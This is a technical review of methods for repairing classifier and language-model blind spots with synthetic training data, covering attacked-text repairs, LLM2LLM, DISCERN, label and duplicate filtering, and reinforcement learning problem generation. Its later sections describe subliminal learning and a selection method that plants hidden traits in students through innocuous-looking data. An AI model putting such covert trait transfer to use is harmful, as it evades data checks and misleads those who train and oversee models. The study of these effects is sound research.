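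GPT-3.5 did better than people in three of the four IMDB settings, although Lippmann and colleagues also list film reviews among the tasks that suit people. Even on MRPC, much of the human advantage comes from BERT under TextFooler. For Llama 2, people left 144 confident errors under TextFooler and 140 under DeepWordBug, while GPT-3.5 left 149 and 164.

People occasionally noticed things that GPT-3.5 missed. When an attack changed "June 15" to "John 15", one crowdworker realised that the new phrase refers to the Bible. Lippmann and colleagues argue that a few such insights can greatly reduce confident errors. That is possible, but they did not measure the effect of any single sample.

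The crowdworkers cost $1,072, at $12 an hour, and took much longer than GPT-3.5, which did an equivalent amount of work for $46. For a large dataset, that 23-fold difference is probably enough reason to choose GPT-3.5. It matters less for a small one like MRPC, where the repair needed only 73 samples and people happened to do best. In either case, it seems wise to check that the workers understand the task before paying them to explain a model's mistakes on it.

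### A small loss of accuracy

Lippmann and colleagues write that accuracy did not decrease, by which they mean that it stayed within one percentage point of the original. This is true of all 24 comparisons between a repaired student and the original. But accuracy fell in 22 of them, by an average of 0.52 points over all 24. The two exceptions were both BERT on film reviews. (An appendix gives one of the accuracies as 95.41% instead of 94.41%, which would turn one of the falls into a tiny rise.)

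Any one of these falls in accuracy could be due to chance. Accuracy is measured on unaltered text, so the original student should score the same whichever attack follows. But the original Llama 2's reported accuracy on QNLI is 90.08% in the TextFooler results and 90.72% in the DeepWordBug results, a gap larger than the average fall. Chance is a less convincing explanation for 22 falls out of 24, although the comparisons are not fully independent because the two teachers started from the same students.

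The written hypotheses probably did not cause the problem. Relabelling lowered accuracy by 0.44 points on average, and by more than one point in two settings.

Half a point of accuracy is about 27 extra mistakes on the 5,463 QNLI test questions. That may be acceptable if the repair prevents hundreds of confident errors. However, Lippmann and colleagues counted confident errors only on text that an attack had altered, while the loss of accuracy is on ordinary text. They say that their method also addresses blind spots that occur without an attack, but they don't report how many confident errors the students made on unaltered text. For a classifier that nobody is likely to attack, the results therefore show the loss of accuracy but not whether the repair reduces confident errors.

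### Planted blind spots

In the main experiment, nobody knew the students' true blind spots, so Lippmann and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which they created the blind spots themselves. They used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, because it had no earlier training that could fill the gaps.

They drew up lists of 600 positive and 600 negative words and used them to filter the film reviews in the training data. They trained one model without the reviews containing the negative words, another without those containing the positive words, and a third without those containing words from a mixture of the two lists. As a control, they removed a similar number of reviews at random for a fourth model. These four models were each trained on between 2,438 and 3,138 reviews, and a fifth was trained on all 25,000.

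Lippmann and colleagues then wrote hypotheses by hand that described the planted gaps exactly, and had a language model write review sentences from them. This test is much easier than a real repair because the teacher is given the correct diagnosis. It measures whether samples written from a correct hypothesis help, but not whether a teacher can find such a hypothesis.

| Training reviews removed | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Fall | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
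|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With negative words | 4,394 | 845 | 80.8% | 76.64% | 77.38% |
| With positive words | 4,607 | 1,201 | 73.9% | 75.10% | 74.25% |
| With words of both kinds | 9,231 | 2,331 | 74.7% | 74.17% | 74.81% |
| At random | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31.5% | 78.55% | 78.61% |
| None | 1,725 | 784 | 54.5% | 88.03% | 88.03% |

The three models with planted blind spots improved the most, far more than the control with a similar amount of training data. This suggests that samples aimed at a known gap have an effect that other retraining does not. But confident errors also fell by 55% in the model with no planted gap, so a large fall alone does not show that a repair has filled a blind spot.

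The accuracy results are harder to reconcile with a successful repair. The models with planted gaps started out 1.9 to 4.4 points less accurate than the control, which is roughly the effect of the gaps themselves, apart from the loss of data. After the repair, two of the models gained less than a point and one lost almost a point, although filling the gaps should have recovered much of the difference. The paper does not report separate results for the test reviews that contain the removed words, which would have been a more direct check.

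### Fewer errors or less confidence

The same test raises doubts about what the repairs changed, because the students were still wrong about as often afterward, but with less confidence. An attack succeeds when it gets the student to switch to a wrong label. In the model that had lost words of both kinds, the attack succeeded on 73.94% of reviews before the repair and 74.01% after it, even though confident errors fell by three quarters. The attack's success rate changed by less than two points in each of the five models.

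The main experiment shows a similar pattern, especially for Llama 2. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, Llama 2's confident errors fell by 27% on average, but its accuracy on attacked text rose by only 0.1 points. With crowdworkers, confident errors fell by 25% and accuracy on attacked text fell by 1.3 points. Llama 2's improvement therefore came almost entirely from lower confidence.

BERT did become more accurate under attack, by about 5 points with either teacher, but even for BERT, the extra correct answers can be a small part of the improvement. On film reviews attacked with TextFooler, GPT-3.5's samples removed 641 of BERT's confident errors but raised its accuracy only from 10.18% to 10.44%, or about 32 more correct answers out of 12,500.

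The two measures can also move in opposite directions. The study's only failed repair was in a QNLI setting in which the crowdworkers' samples increased BERT's confident errors. BERT's accuracy on attacked text still rose from 8.91% to 14.89%, one of the better results on that measure.

These figures need some caution because the paper's attack statistics are inconsistent. On film reviews, for example, DeepWordBug lowered the original BERT's accuracy from 95.40% to 9.54%, which implies that it overturned about 90% of the correct answers, but the paper reports a success rate of 59.41%. Still, the reported success rates also changed little after the repairs, by less than two points on average for each pairing of student and teacher.

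Part of the pattern may arise because the attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which often leaves the student only slightly in favour of the wrong answer. Of roughly 11,200 attacked film reviews that the original BERT got wrong under TextFooler, only 1,882 were confident errors. Many of the others were presumably not far below the confidence threshold, so a modest shift in confidence can greatly change the number of confident errors.

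Lower confidence still helps a person catch mistakes if it occurs mainly on wrong answers. Lippmann and colleagues conclude that their method improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. But their plots show confidence only for wrong answers. If the student also became less confident in its correct answers, a person would have more answers to check and no better idea of which were wrong.

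Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment, is also a much simpler way to lower confidence. In a two-class model, confidence depends on the gap between the scores of the two labels, and temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number. A gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, and dividing it by 2 lowers the confidence to 0.62, which is below the threshold. This changes no answers and requires no new samples. A comparison with temperature scaling would have shown how much the synthetic samples add, but the study compared its method only with relabelling.

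The repaired students did become somewhat harder to fool. In 20 of the 24 comparisons, the attack had to change a larger share of the words than before. For BERT on film reviews under TextFooler, the share rose from 4.6% to 7.6% with GPT-3.5's samples and 9.0% with the crowdworkers'. At 230 words per review, the attack had to change about 17 or 21 words instead of 11.

Even this benefit may be limited to familiar attacks. Lippmann and colleagues tested each student with the same kind of attack they had used to find its errors. They never tested a student repaired with errors from TextFooler's synonyms on DeepWordBug's misspellings, or vice versa. They already had everything they needed to do so, and the test would have helped show whether the hypotheses applied beyond the errors they were based on.

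### Whether the description itself helps

The study also doesn't show whether writing hypotheses improved the results. Lippmann asks in the dissertation how the method compares with "untargeted data augmentation", but the experiment did not include samples that GPT-3.5 wrote without a hypothesis. Perhaps any new text from a capable model would have worked as well. Lippmann and colleagues did not report separate results for abstraction and extrapolation, so there is no direct evidence that extrapolation found new blind spots.

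In *DISCERN*, Menon and Srivastava (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the description. They grouped validation examples by meaning and selected the clusters with above-average error rates. GPT-3.5 then wrote new training samples by imitating examples from the cluster, by following its first description of the cluster, or by following a description that a second model had helped it refine.

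The second model, Mixtral, checked whether the description fitted each example inside and outside the cluster. GPT-3.5 revised the description for up to five rounds, until it fitted more than 80% of the examples inside and less than 20% of those outside. A description like "reviews that use negative adjectives" would fail because it fits too many reviews that the student classifies correctly.

The table shows the accuracy of the student model, DistilBERT (a small version of BERT), after training on 1,000 added samples. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting news articles by topic (AG News) and judging the sentiment of tweets about COVID.

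| | TREC | AG News | COVID tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 58.48% | 75.80% | 47.68% |
| Samples that imitate examples | 78.04% | 80.68% | 48.08% |
| Samples from a first description | 78.98% | 80.96% | 48.60% |
| Samples from a refined description | 79.21% | 83.44% | 49.06% |

Most of the improvement on TREC and AG News came from adding samples at all. Menon and Srivastava also ran each task with 500 samples. Over all six comparisons, first descriptions beat plain imitation by about 0.2 points on average, and refined ones beat it by about 1 point. The largest gain, 2.8 points on AG News, accounts for nearly half of the refined descriptions' total advantage. Results typically varied by one or two points between training runs, so the advantage of first descriptions is too small to show that they help.

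First descriptions reduced errors in the weak clusters less than imitation or refined descriptions did. On the COVID tweets, the median error rate in these clusters was 72.7% before the repair. It fell to 31.0% with imitation, 40.9% with first descriptions and 27.8% with refined ones. The hypotheses in Lippmann and colleagues' study were all first descriptions, so they may have contributed less to the results than the fresh samples did.

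The results for a larger student, RoBERTa-large, were less consistent. Refined descriptions beat imitation in three of four comparisons but scored lower on AG News with 500 samples (55.4% compared with 58.9%). Accuracy in that setting varied by more than ten points between runs. Menon and Srivastava also scored the students on the same validation data that the clusters came from, so the gains on new text might be smaller.

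It is unclear why refinement helps. In the published AG News example, the first description refers to articles that "discuss" legal and regulatory challenges in technology. In the refined version, the issues "are debated". Menon and Srivastava consider this more precise, but changing one verb seems unlikely to produce much better samples.

Refinement may matter less when a stronger model writes the descriptions. When the stronger GPT-4 Turbo wrote them instead of GPT-3.5, accuracy with first descriptions rose to 81.12% on TREC and 86.44% on AG News. With refined descriptions, it was 79.62% and 86.85%. Two datasets are limited evidence, but today's models are far stronger than both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, so they may need less help to write a useful description.

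Descriptions can also help people understand a student's failures. Menon and Srivastava had 24 crowdworkers judge whether new texts belonged to a weak cluster. Those who read a description were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw only examples. This may be the best reason to write hypotheses down, because a person who understands a failure can reject a bad repair before anyone trains on it.

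More recently, Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*. They had frontier models analyse the errors of a weaker model that handles both images and text, then propose examples to correct its reasoning. They produced more than 553,000 examples, compared with 2,095 in Lippmann and colleagues' largest repair.

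A description can fit a cluster and still miss the cause of the errors. If most of the misclassified reviews are about horror films, "reviews of horror films" would pass Mixtral's check even if the real problem is sarcasm. *UNMASK* (2026) tests causes more directly. A language model writes each suspected cause as a small program that checks a text for a feature, such as a particular phrase, and returns true or false. After a statistical check on the dataset, the method removes each feature with minimal edits and keeps only those whose removal changes the student's prediction.

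The "thoughtless" error already comes with a small test of this kind. Changing one word changed the student's answer, which shows that the word mattered in that review. Testing the crowdworker's broader idea about unwillingness and lack of ability would require making similar edits to other reviews and seeing whether the student fails on those too.

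## Generating samples, labelling them and filtering out bad ones

To turn a description of a failure into training data, the teacher has to write new samples, and each one needs a correct label. How well the samples fit the failure depends partly on the information the teacher is given.

### What the teacher receives and returns

The teacher needs at least the item that the student got wrong and the correct answer. *LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues, 2024) gave its teacher only these and asked for a similar item with its own answer. Without the student's wrong answer, the teacher had evidence that the item was hard but not of what had gone wrong. Given "With this cast it should have been a triumph", such a teacher might write another complaint about a cast and leave out the "should have been" that caused the error.

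In one of the training setups in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a teacher model reads a question and one wrong attempt, identifies the first wrong step, explains the mistake and rewrites the solution from there. The student model trains on the correction only if its final answer is right. This check can miss a bad step that happens to lead to the right answer. It also works only for existing questions, because a new question has no answer key until the teacher writes one.

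### LLM2LLM, step by step

LLM2LLM is a simple version of the repair loop for tasks with very little training data. The student was Llama-2-7B and the usual teacher was GPT-3.5. The method starts from a small set of labelled examples, called seeds, and repeats four steps:

1. Train a fresh copy of the student on all the data collected so far.
2. Test it on the seeds and collect the ones it gets wrong.
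3. Have the teacher write one new example for each of those seeds.
4. Add the new examples to the training data.

The student is tested on seed examples whose answers it has just trained on, so the method targets those it still gets wrong.

The teacher works only from seeds, never from examples that it wrote earlier. Lee and colleagues had two reasons for this rule. Some of the teacher's examples contained logical errors, which further copying could spread. The rule also limits how fast the dataset grows. Suppose there are n seeds, and let p_min and p_max be the smallest and largest shares of items that the student gets wrong in any round. After j rounds, the size of the dataset D satisfies

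without the rule: |D| ≥ n(1 + p_min)^j

with the rule: |D| ≤ n(1 + j · p_max).

With 100 seeds and half of the tested items wrong in every round, both bounds are exact:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule: 100 × 1.5^j | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 | 759 |
| With the rule: 100 × (1 + 0.5j) | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |

The real difference was larger because Lee and colleagues ran ten rounds. From 100 seeds of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the teacher wrote 471 new examples with the rule and 4,302 without it. Both totals are about what we would expect if the student got slightly under half of the items wrong in each round. But the student trained on the larger set scored lower, at 18.32% compared with 23.75%. On CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about court rulings, the scores were closer, at 63.75% compared with 64.50%. Spreading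 errors could explain the loss on GSM8K, but Lee and colleagues did not count the errors in either set.

Retraining the student from scratch in every round also gave higher accuracy than continuing from the previous round's student, with 23.75% versus 14.71% on GSM8K and 64.50% versus 60.50% on CaseHOLD. Lee and colleagues suspect that the continued student overfitted to the seeds. The continued student also received less new data, 230 examples instead of 471 on GSM8K, probably because a student that has memorised the seeds gets few of them wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of restarting from that of having more samples.

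The table shows the main results for the smallest and largest seed sets on four tasks.

| Task | Seeds | Examples added | Accuracy with seeds only | Accuracy with LLM2LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74 | 391 | 0.99% | 19.56% |
| | 7,473 | 14,925 | 36.01% | 41.24% |
| CaseHOLD (court rulings) | 225 | 490 | 33.94% | 66.50% |
| | 45,000 | 5,805 | 87.94% | 88.14% |
| TREC (types of question) | 60 | 105 | 26.20% | 78.80% |
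| | 120 | 44 | 81.20% | 91.20% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 20 | 44 | 52.87% | 92.66% |
| | 40 | 14 | 82.80% | 94.04% |

The gains are largest where data is scarcest, but those comparisons are also the least reliable. Training made three passes over the data in batches of 128, so a student with 60 seeds had its weights updated only three times. On TREC, going from 60 to 90 seeds raised the accuracy from seeds alone from 26.20% to 80.80%, even though the number of updates stayed at three. Since 30 more examples can make that much difference, a gain of 50 points over the 26.20% figure is weak evidence for the method.

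Lee and colleagues also chose the best of the ten rounds by its score on the GSM8K and TREC test sets, which favours LLM2LLM over a method that gets one attempt. This advantage matters most when the difference between methods is small. Writing new examples from all 100 GSM8K seeds, instead of only the failed ones, gave 18.12% with a similar number of samples, compared with 23.73% for LLM2LLM. Some of that difference may come from picking the best round.

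### Diagnosing errors in images and text

Stan and colleagues gave the teacher more information. Their student was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, and their teacher was GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They tested both on the training questions from four datasets: photographs taken by people with visual impairments (VizWiz), infographics (InfoVQA), science questions (ScienceQA) and questions requiring outside knowledge (OK-VQA). They kept the questions that LLaVA got wrong and GPT-4o got right. This selection makes it more likely that the teacher can handle the material, but it excludes any blind spot the two models share.

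For each failure, GPT-4o received the image, the question, the correct answer and LLaVA's wrong answer. It described the image, looked for details that might have misled LLaVA, and suggested where LLaVA's reasoning had gone wrong. It then proposed ten new examples. The diagnosis is a guess, because GPT-4o had LLaVA's answer but no record of how LLaVA reached it.

For infographics and science, the new questions used the original images, since image generators often draw text inaccurately. For OK-VQA, GPT-4o also described new images, and an image generator drew ten versions of each. The VizWiz samples were made both ways.

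GPT-4o then graded its own samples from 1 to 3, where 3 meant that the answer was correct, specific and the only valid one. Stan and colleagues kept only the samples that scored 3. This removed 5% of the infographic samples, 29% of the science samples, 34% of the VizWiz samples with real images and 81% of those with generated images. The final dataset had 553,992 examples.

Stan and colleagues compared synthetic questions with real data by adding either each dataset's own training questions or an equal number of synthetic ones to about 625,000 ordinary training examples.

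| | Added examples | Nothing added | Real data | Synthetic data | Largest synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA | 10,074 | 26.7 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 34.3 (86,000 examples) |
| ScienceQA | 5,585 | 70.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 73.0 (21,984 examples) |
| OK-VQA | 9,009 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 61.3 | 61.5 (124,922 examples) |

The synthetic data worked better than real data on two of the three datasets, but on those two the real data made the student worse than adding nothing, so it was a weak baseline. On infographics, real data did help, and it was slightly better than the same amount of synthetic data. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the synthetic samples targeted failures and came from a stronger model.

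More samples did not always help. On OK-VQA, a nearly fourteenfold increase raised the score by only 0.2 points. Those samples all came from 607 failures, about 200 samples per failure, and many differed only in the version of the image.

Filtering improved scores modestly. Without it, the ScienceQA score fell from 73.0 to 72.2. The OK-VQA score fell to 58.8, but the paper gives two figures for the filtered data, 61.5 and 63.3. Training on only the lowest-graded OK-VQA samples still gave 57.5, slightly above the 57.0 with no added samples. Either many of the rejected samples were usable, or the student learned something from them despite their wrong answers, such as the expected answer style.

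### False labels

A false label can teach the student the same error that the repair is supposed to remove. The most direct check is to have people read a sample of the data. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, did this for data from four language models. For each image caption, a model wrote one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false, following the same instructions that crowdworkers had used to write an earlier dataset, SNLI.

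Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each source. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 92.7% of the crowdworkers' and 77.0% of those from PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. For sentences that had to be true, they agreed with only 84% of GPT-4's labels and 62% of PaLM 2's, so it makes sense to check each type of label separately. They left PaLM 2's data out of the rest of the study.

Reading every sample would defeat the purpose of having a model write them. A common alternative is to have a model answer each new question several times and keep the question only if most of the answers match its label. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. But errors in a blind spot are not independent, so a majority vote would confirm mistakes like those DeepSeek V4 Flash kept repeating when Wu and Xiao asked it again.

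A second model can act as judge instead, and it helps most when its errors differ from the teacher's. GPT-4o's grades of its own samples are weak evidence because a misunderstanding that produced a wrong answer can also make the answer look right. Three members of the team checked 200 samples by hand and gave the answers an average of 2.78 out of 3. Each imperfect answer loses one or two points, so between 11% and 22% of the answers were wrong, doubtful or ambiguous.

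### Near-duplicates

A model learns little more from a hundred copies of a sample than from one. The usual check for duplicates measures shared wording, often with a ROUGE score, which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. LLM2LLM discards a new example only if its score against an earlier one is above 0.95. Lee and colleagues chose this loose limit to keep examples close to the original task.

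That limit is loose. In one seed problem, Katrina earns $5 for joining a recycling program and another $5 for each friend who signs up. Airoboros, one of the weaker teachers that Lee and colleagues tried, changed the name to Sophie, altered the amounts and kept everything else. The new problem shares 68 of its 74 words with the original, in the same order, which is about 92%, so it should pass. GPT-4 Turbo moved the story to a library and reworded most of it. Both versions require the same calculation as the original, so checking the wording can't show whether either adds a new kind of problem.

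A stricter limit can remove useful samples. "It could have been funnier" is negative and "It could not have been funnier" is positive, but they differ by only one word. They score about 0.91 on a common version of ROUGE, so a limit of 0.85 would discard one of them. A repair needs such pairs, so it seems better to apply a similarity limit only to samples with the same label.

### Samples that miss the blind spot

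A sample can be correct and original but unrelated to the failure, because the teacher may have misread the error. When Stan and colleagues tried a smaller teacher, Qwen2-VL-7B, it sometimes focused on irrelevant details, such as a kite in the sky. The student trained on its samples did 6.5% worse on OK-VQA than the one trained on GPT-4o's, although Qwen's samples were also less varied and had lower grades.

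One check is to run the student on each new sample and keep those it gets wrong, as He and colleagues did in their repairs of text classifiers. But a student also appears to fail when it is right and the label is false. Suppose that 10 of 100 new samples for a two-class task have false labels and the student gives the true answer 70% of the time. Its answer will differ from the label on 27 of the 90 correctly labelled samples and 7 of the 10 mislabelled ones. Of the 34 samples kept, 21% will have false labels, about twice the original share. Labels therefore need checking after this step as well as before it.

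A sample may expose a genuine failure but belong to a different blind spot from the one being targeted. A second model can check whether each new sample fits the failure hypothesis, much as Menon and Srivastava used Mixtral to test descriptions against existing examples. This check can detect when the teacher model's samples don't match its own description, but not when the description is wrong.

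### Patterns that give away the label

A student model can also learn the wrong pattern from correctly labelled samples, such as simply linking "could have been" to a negative label.

Proebsting and Poliak tested for such shortcuts by having classifiers guess whether a sentence was true, possible or false without seeing the caption it was meant to be judged against. Without shortcuts, a classifier should get little more than a third right. A BERT classifier got 72% right on the crowdworkers' sentences and between 86% and 96% on those written by language models. GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but they were still easy to guess without the caption.

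This happened because the generated sentences were repetitive. When asked for a false sentence, GPT-4 often wrote that someone was swimming in a pool, a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 examples. Sentences containing the word "swimming" were false 92% of the time. A very simple classifier using only ten such words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data, while ten words barely helped on the human data.

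Using several teachers may not solve this, because the classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did well on the others'. The test also misses patterns that involve both halves of an example, such as true sentences that reuse many words from the caption. It doesn't suit film reviews, which have no second half to hide. For those, one can train a simple word-counting classifier on the new samples and look at which words it relies on.

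### Traits that come with the samples

A student model can also pick up traits unrelated to the repair. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) trained three models on answers that two of them had written to 52,000 general instructions. They then measured the students' answer length, toxicity, social bias and other characteristics.

Answer length changed most, more than doubling both when Llama 2 7B learned from Mixtral and when Mixtral learned from Llama 2 7B. One of the two teachers presumably wrote shorter answers than its student, so the students can't both have been moving toward their teacher's usual length. Social bias sometimes fell even when the teacher was more biased than the student. Toxicity scores rose by at least 8% in five of the six pairings and by 40% in the worst. Shimabucoro and colleagues note that further training can weaken a model's earlier safety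 training, so the rise in toxicity may not have come from the teachers. Measuring the teacher is therefore not enough to predict how the student will change.

Students also inherited some of their teacher's preferences. When choosing the better of two answers, they agreed more often with the model whose data they had trained on, by up to 13.2%. A student trained this way is therefore a poor independent judge of its teacher's samples.

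Filtering can work on measurable traits. Shimabucoro and colleagues generated several answers to each instruction and trained on the one that scored best on a chosen trait, which reduced toxicity by up to 40%. Other biases are harder to remove. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) tested three remedies for biases passed on through synthetic data, and none worked consistently across tasks and types of bias.

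OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from real products, in which several versions of ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. A reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other responses. OpenAI found many such answers in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, so reusing model-written text had probably reinforced the habit, though OpenAI did not measure by how much.

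OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. People had noticed the habit because goblins are conspicuous. The filter still needed some judgement, since "raccoon" and "pigeon" turned out to be part of the pattern but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Traits that leave no visible trace

A student model can pick up some of its teacher model's traits from data that appears unrelated to them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the best-known experiments, a teacher prompted to love owls generates only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers starts to prefer owls.

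In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found the same effect in ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. One model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, a keyword filter removed references to the animal, and a second model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases it rechecked. They then trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of the paraphrases. When the animal was the dolphin, this copy chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no assigned favourite. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Training on paraphrases of insults to dolphins had almost as large an effect, at 18.1 points.

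A sample can pass every check on its meaning and still give a trait to the student model trained on it, but this effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the inner dimension of the LoRA matrices and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. With an inner dimension of 32, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under its training prompt but in only 12.9% without that prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

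Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activations in a consistent direction, which slightly affects everything it writes, including numbers. A student trained to imitate those numbers learns a similar shift, and if it started as the same model, the shift also makes it prefer owls. When Blank and colleagues undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the preference disappeared. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely passes between them.

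This suggests that the risk is greatest when the teacher is a specially prompted or retrained copy of the student and the repair uses LoRA. LLM2LLM is probably safe from this form of transmission, because its teacher and student were different models and it trained all the student's weights.

Filters can carry traits too, even when the teacher writes nothing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examined a method that selects from existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a question x, a preferred answer y⁺, a rejected answer y⁻ and a hidden instruction s, each pair gets the score

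w = [log P(y⁺|x, s) − log P(y⁻|x, s)] − [log P(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x)].

P is the teacher's probability for an answer. The score is high when the hidden instruction makes the teacher favour y⁺ over y⁻ more than it otherwise would. Training on the selected pairs strengthens the hidden trait, and here the effect does reach different student models. This selection was deliberate, but a judge with an accidental preference might select pairs in a similar way on a smaller scale.

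In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge can pass a preference to a student model only by scoring the student's own writing. The student wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. The student picked up the judge's preference in 17 of the 46 usable settings. The effects were small, roughly a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animal names, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

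A repair loop may run for many rounds, so it matters how long such traits last. In Vo, Nguyen and colleagues' *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student model trained on numbers written by the model before it. A preference for owls appeared in 55.6% of the first student's answers and 21.1% of the tenth's. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their activations still showed a shift towards them. Testing behaviour under one prompt can therefore miss a trait that appears under another. Testing only for the teacher's exact preference can also miss changes in related traits, which *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found can increase too.

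Prevention is difficult because, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing methods require knowing which trait to look for. However, in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) could tell from a student model's weights alone which hidden trait it had, in nearly every case. Gisler and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of recording which model wrote each sample and testing that model directly for unwanted traits before using its data.

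## Writing new problems for reinforcement learning

A student model can also learn from its own solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the student attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The teacher supplies only the problem and the final answer, so the student never imitates the teacher's wording or reasoning. Blind spots are hard to repair this way because the repair starts from problems the student fails, and the student learns only from problems it sometimes solves.

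### Why constant failure teaches nothing

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the student's attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose the student makes G attempts, and attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of that attempt is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem leaves the student's weights unchanged.

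For a student that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of a group with no learning signal is p^G + (1 − p)^G, a formula given in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026). With eight attempts, it gives these values:

| Chance of solving the problem (p) | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no signal | 100% | 92% | 43% | 10% | 1% | 43% | 100% |

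Sixteen attempts would lower the 43% to 19%, but no number of attempts helps when p is zero.

Most problems in a large collection can be useless for training a strong model. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, gave about 78,000 maths problems to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. The model attempted each problem eight times, and had both successes and failures on only 12.2% of them. It failed every attempt on 6.3% and succeeded on every attempt on the rest.

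Continued training rarely teaches a model to solve the hardest problems. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found that the small model Qwen3-1.7B failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in all 64 attempts. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the whole set, the model still failed more than three quarters of the 147 in eight new attempts.

One remedy is to keep the problem and reveal part of a stronger model's solution. When Zhu and Han revealed the first quarter of each solution, the student solved 34.0% of the 147 problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 2.2%. They then trained the student on 128 of these problems while gradually withdrawing the hints. It averaged 47.3 on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.3 after the same number of steps on all 2,000 problems without hints. The other remedy is to write new problems that exercise the same skills but that the student can sometimes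 solve.

### From failed problems to new ones

In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote such problems for Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024. The student first trains for 200 steps on existing maths problems, because an untrained student fails many problems that it would master quickly, and those failures are a poor guide to what training it needs.

During this first stage, the method records the student's accuracy aₜ on each problem in each pass t through the data. A problem x counts as a weakness if its accuracy never reaches 50% and trends downward:

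F(x) = 1 if max aₜ < 0.5 and slope(a₁, …, a_T) < 0; otherwise F(x) = 0.

A problem whose accuracy falls from 38% to 25% to 13% qualifies, while one whose accuracy rises from 13% to 25% to 38% does not, because the student is already learning it. As written, the formula also excludes a problem that the student fails on every attempt, since its accuracy stays at zero and so has a slope of zero. Liang and colleagues clearly meant to include such problems, so the condition should probably be "zero or less". The rule selected 915 of about 12,000 problems for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) student and 1,905 of 17,545 for the 32B student.

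A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then lists the concepts behind each failed problem. The method recombines concepts from the same branch of maths, favouring those that often occur together or have similar meanings, and Llama writes a new problem for each combination. A list of concepts is a weak failure hypothesis, because it identifies the subject of a problem but not the student's mistake. In the published example, the failed problem concerns two points on opposite sides of a triangle's plane. One of the new problems is to find how far a point is from the centre of a circle, given two tangents. Both involve geometry and distance, but learning to solve the second may not help the student much with the first.

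Branches of maths with higher failure rates receive more new problems. With a total budget N and a failure rate Fᵢ in branch i, the branch receives

nᵢ = N · Fᵢ / (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_k).

Suppose the student fails 20% of geometry problems, 15% of precalculus and 5% of algebra. The rates total 40%, so geometry receives half of the budget, precalculus three eighths and algebra one eighth. Liang and colleagues started with a budget of one million candidates, which would give the three subjects 500,000, 375,000 and 125,000.

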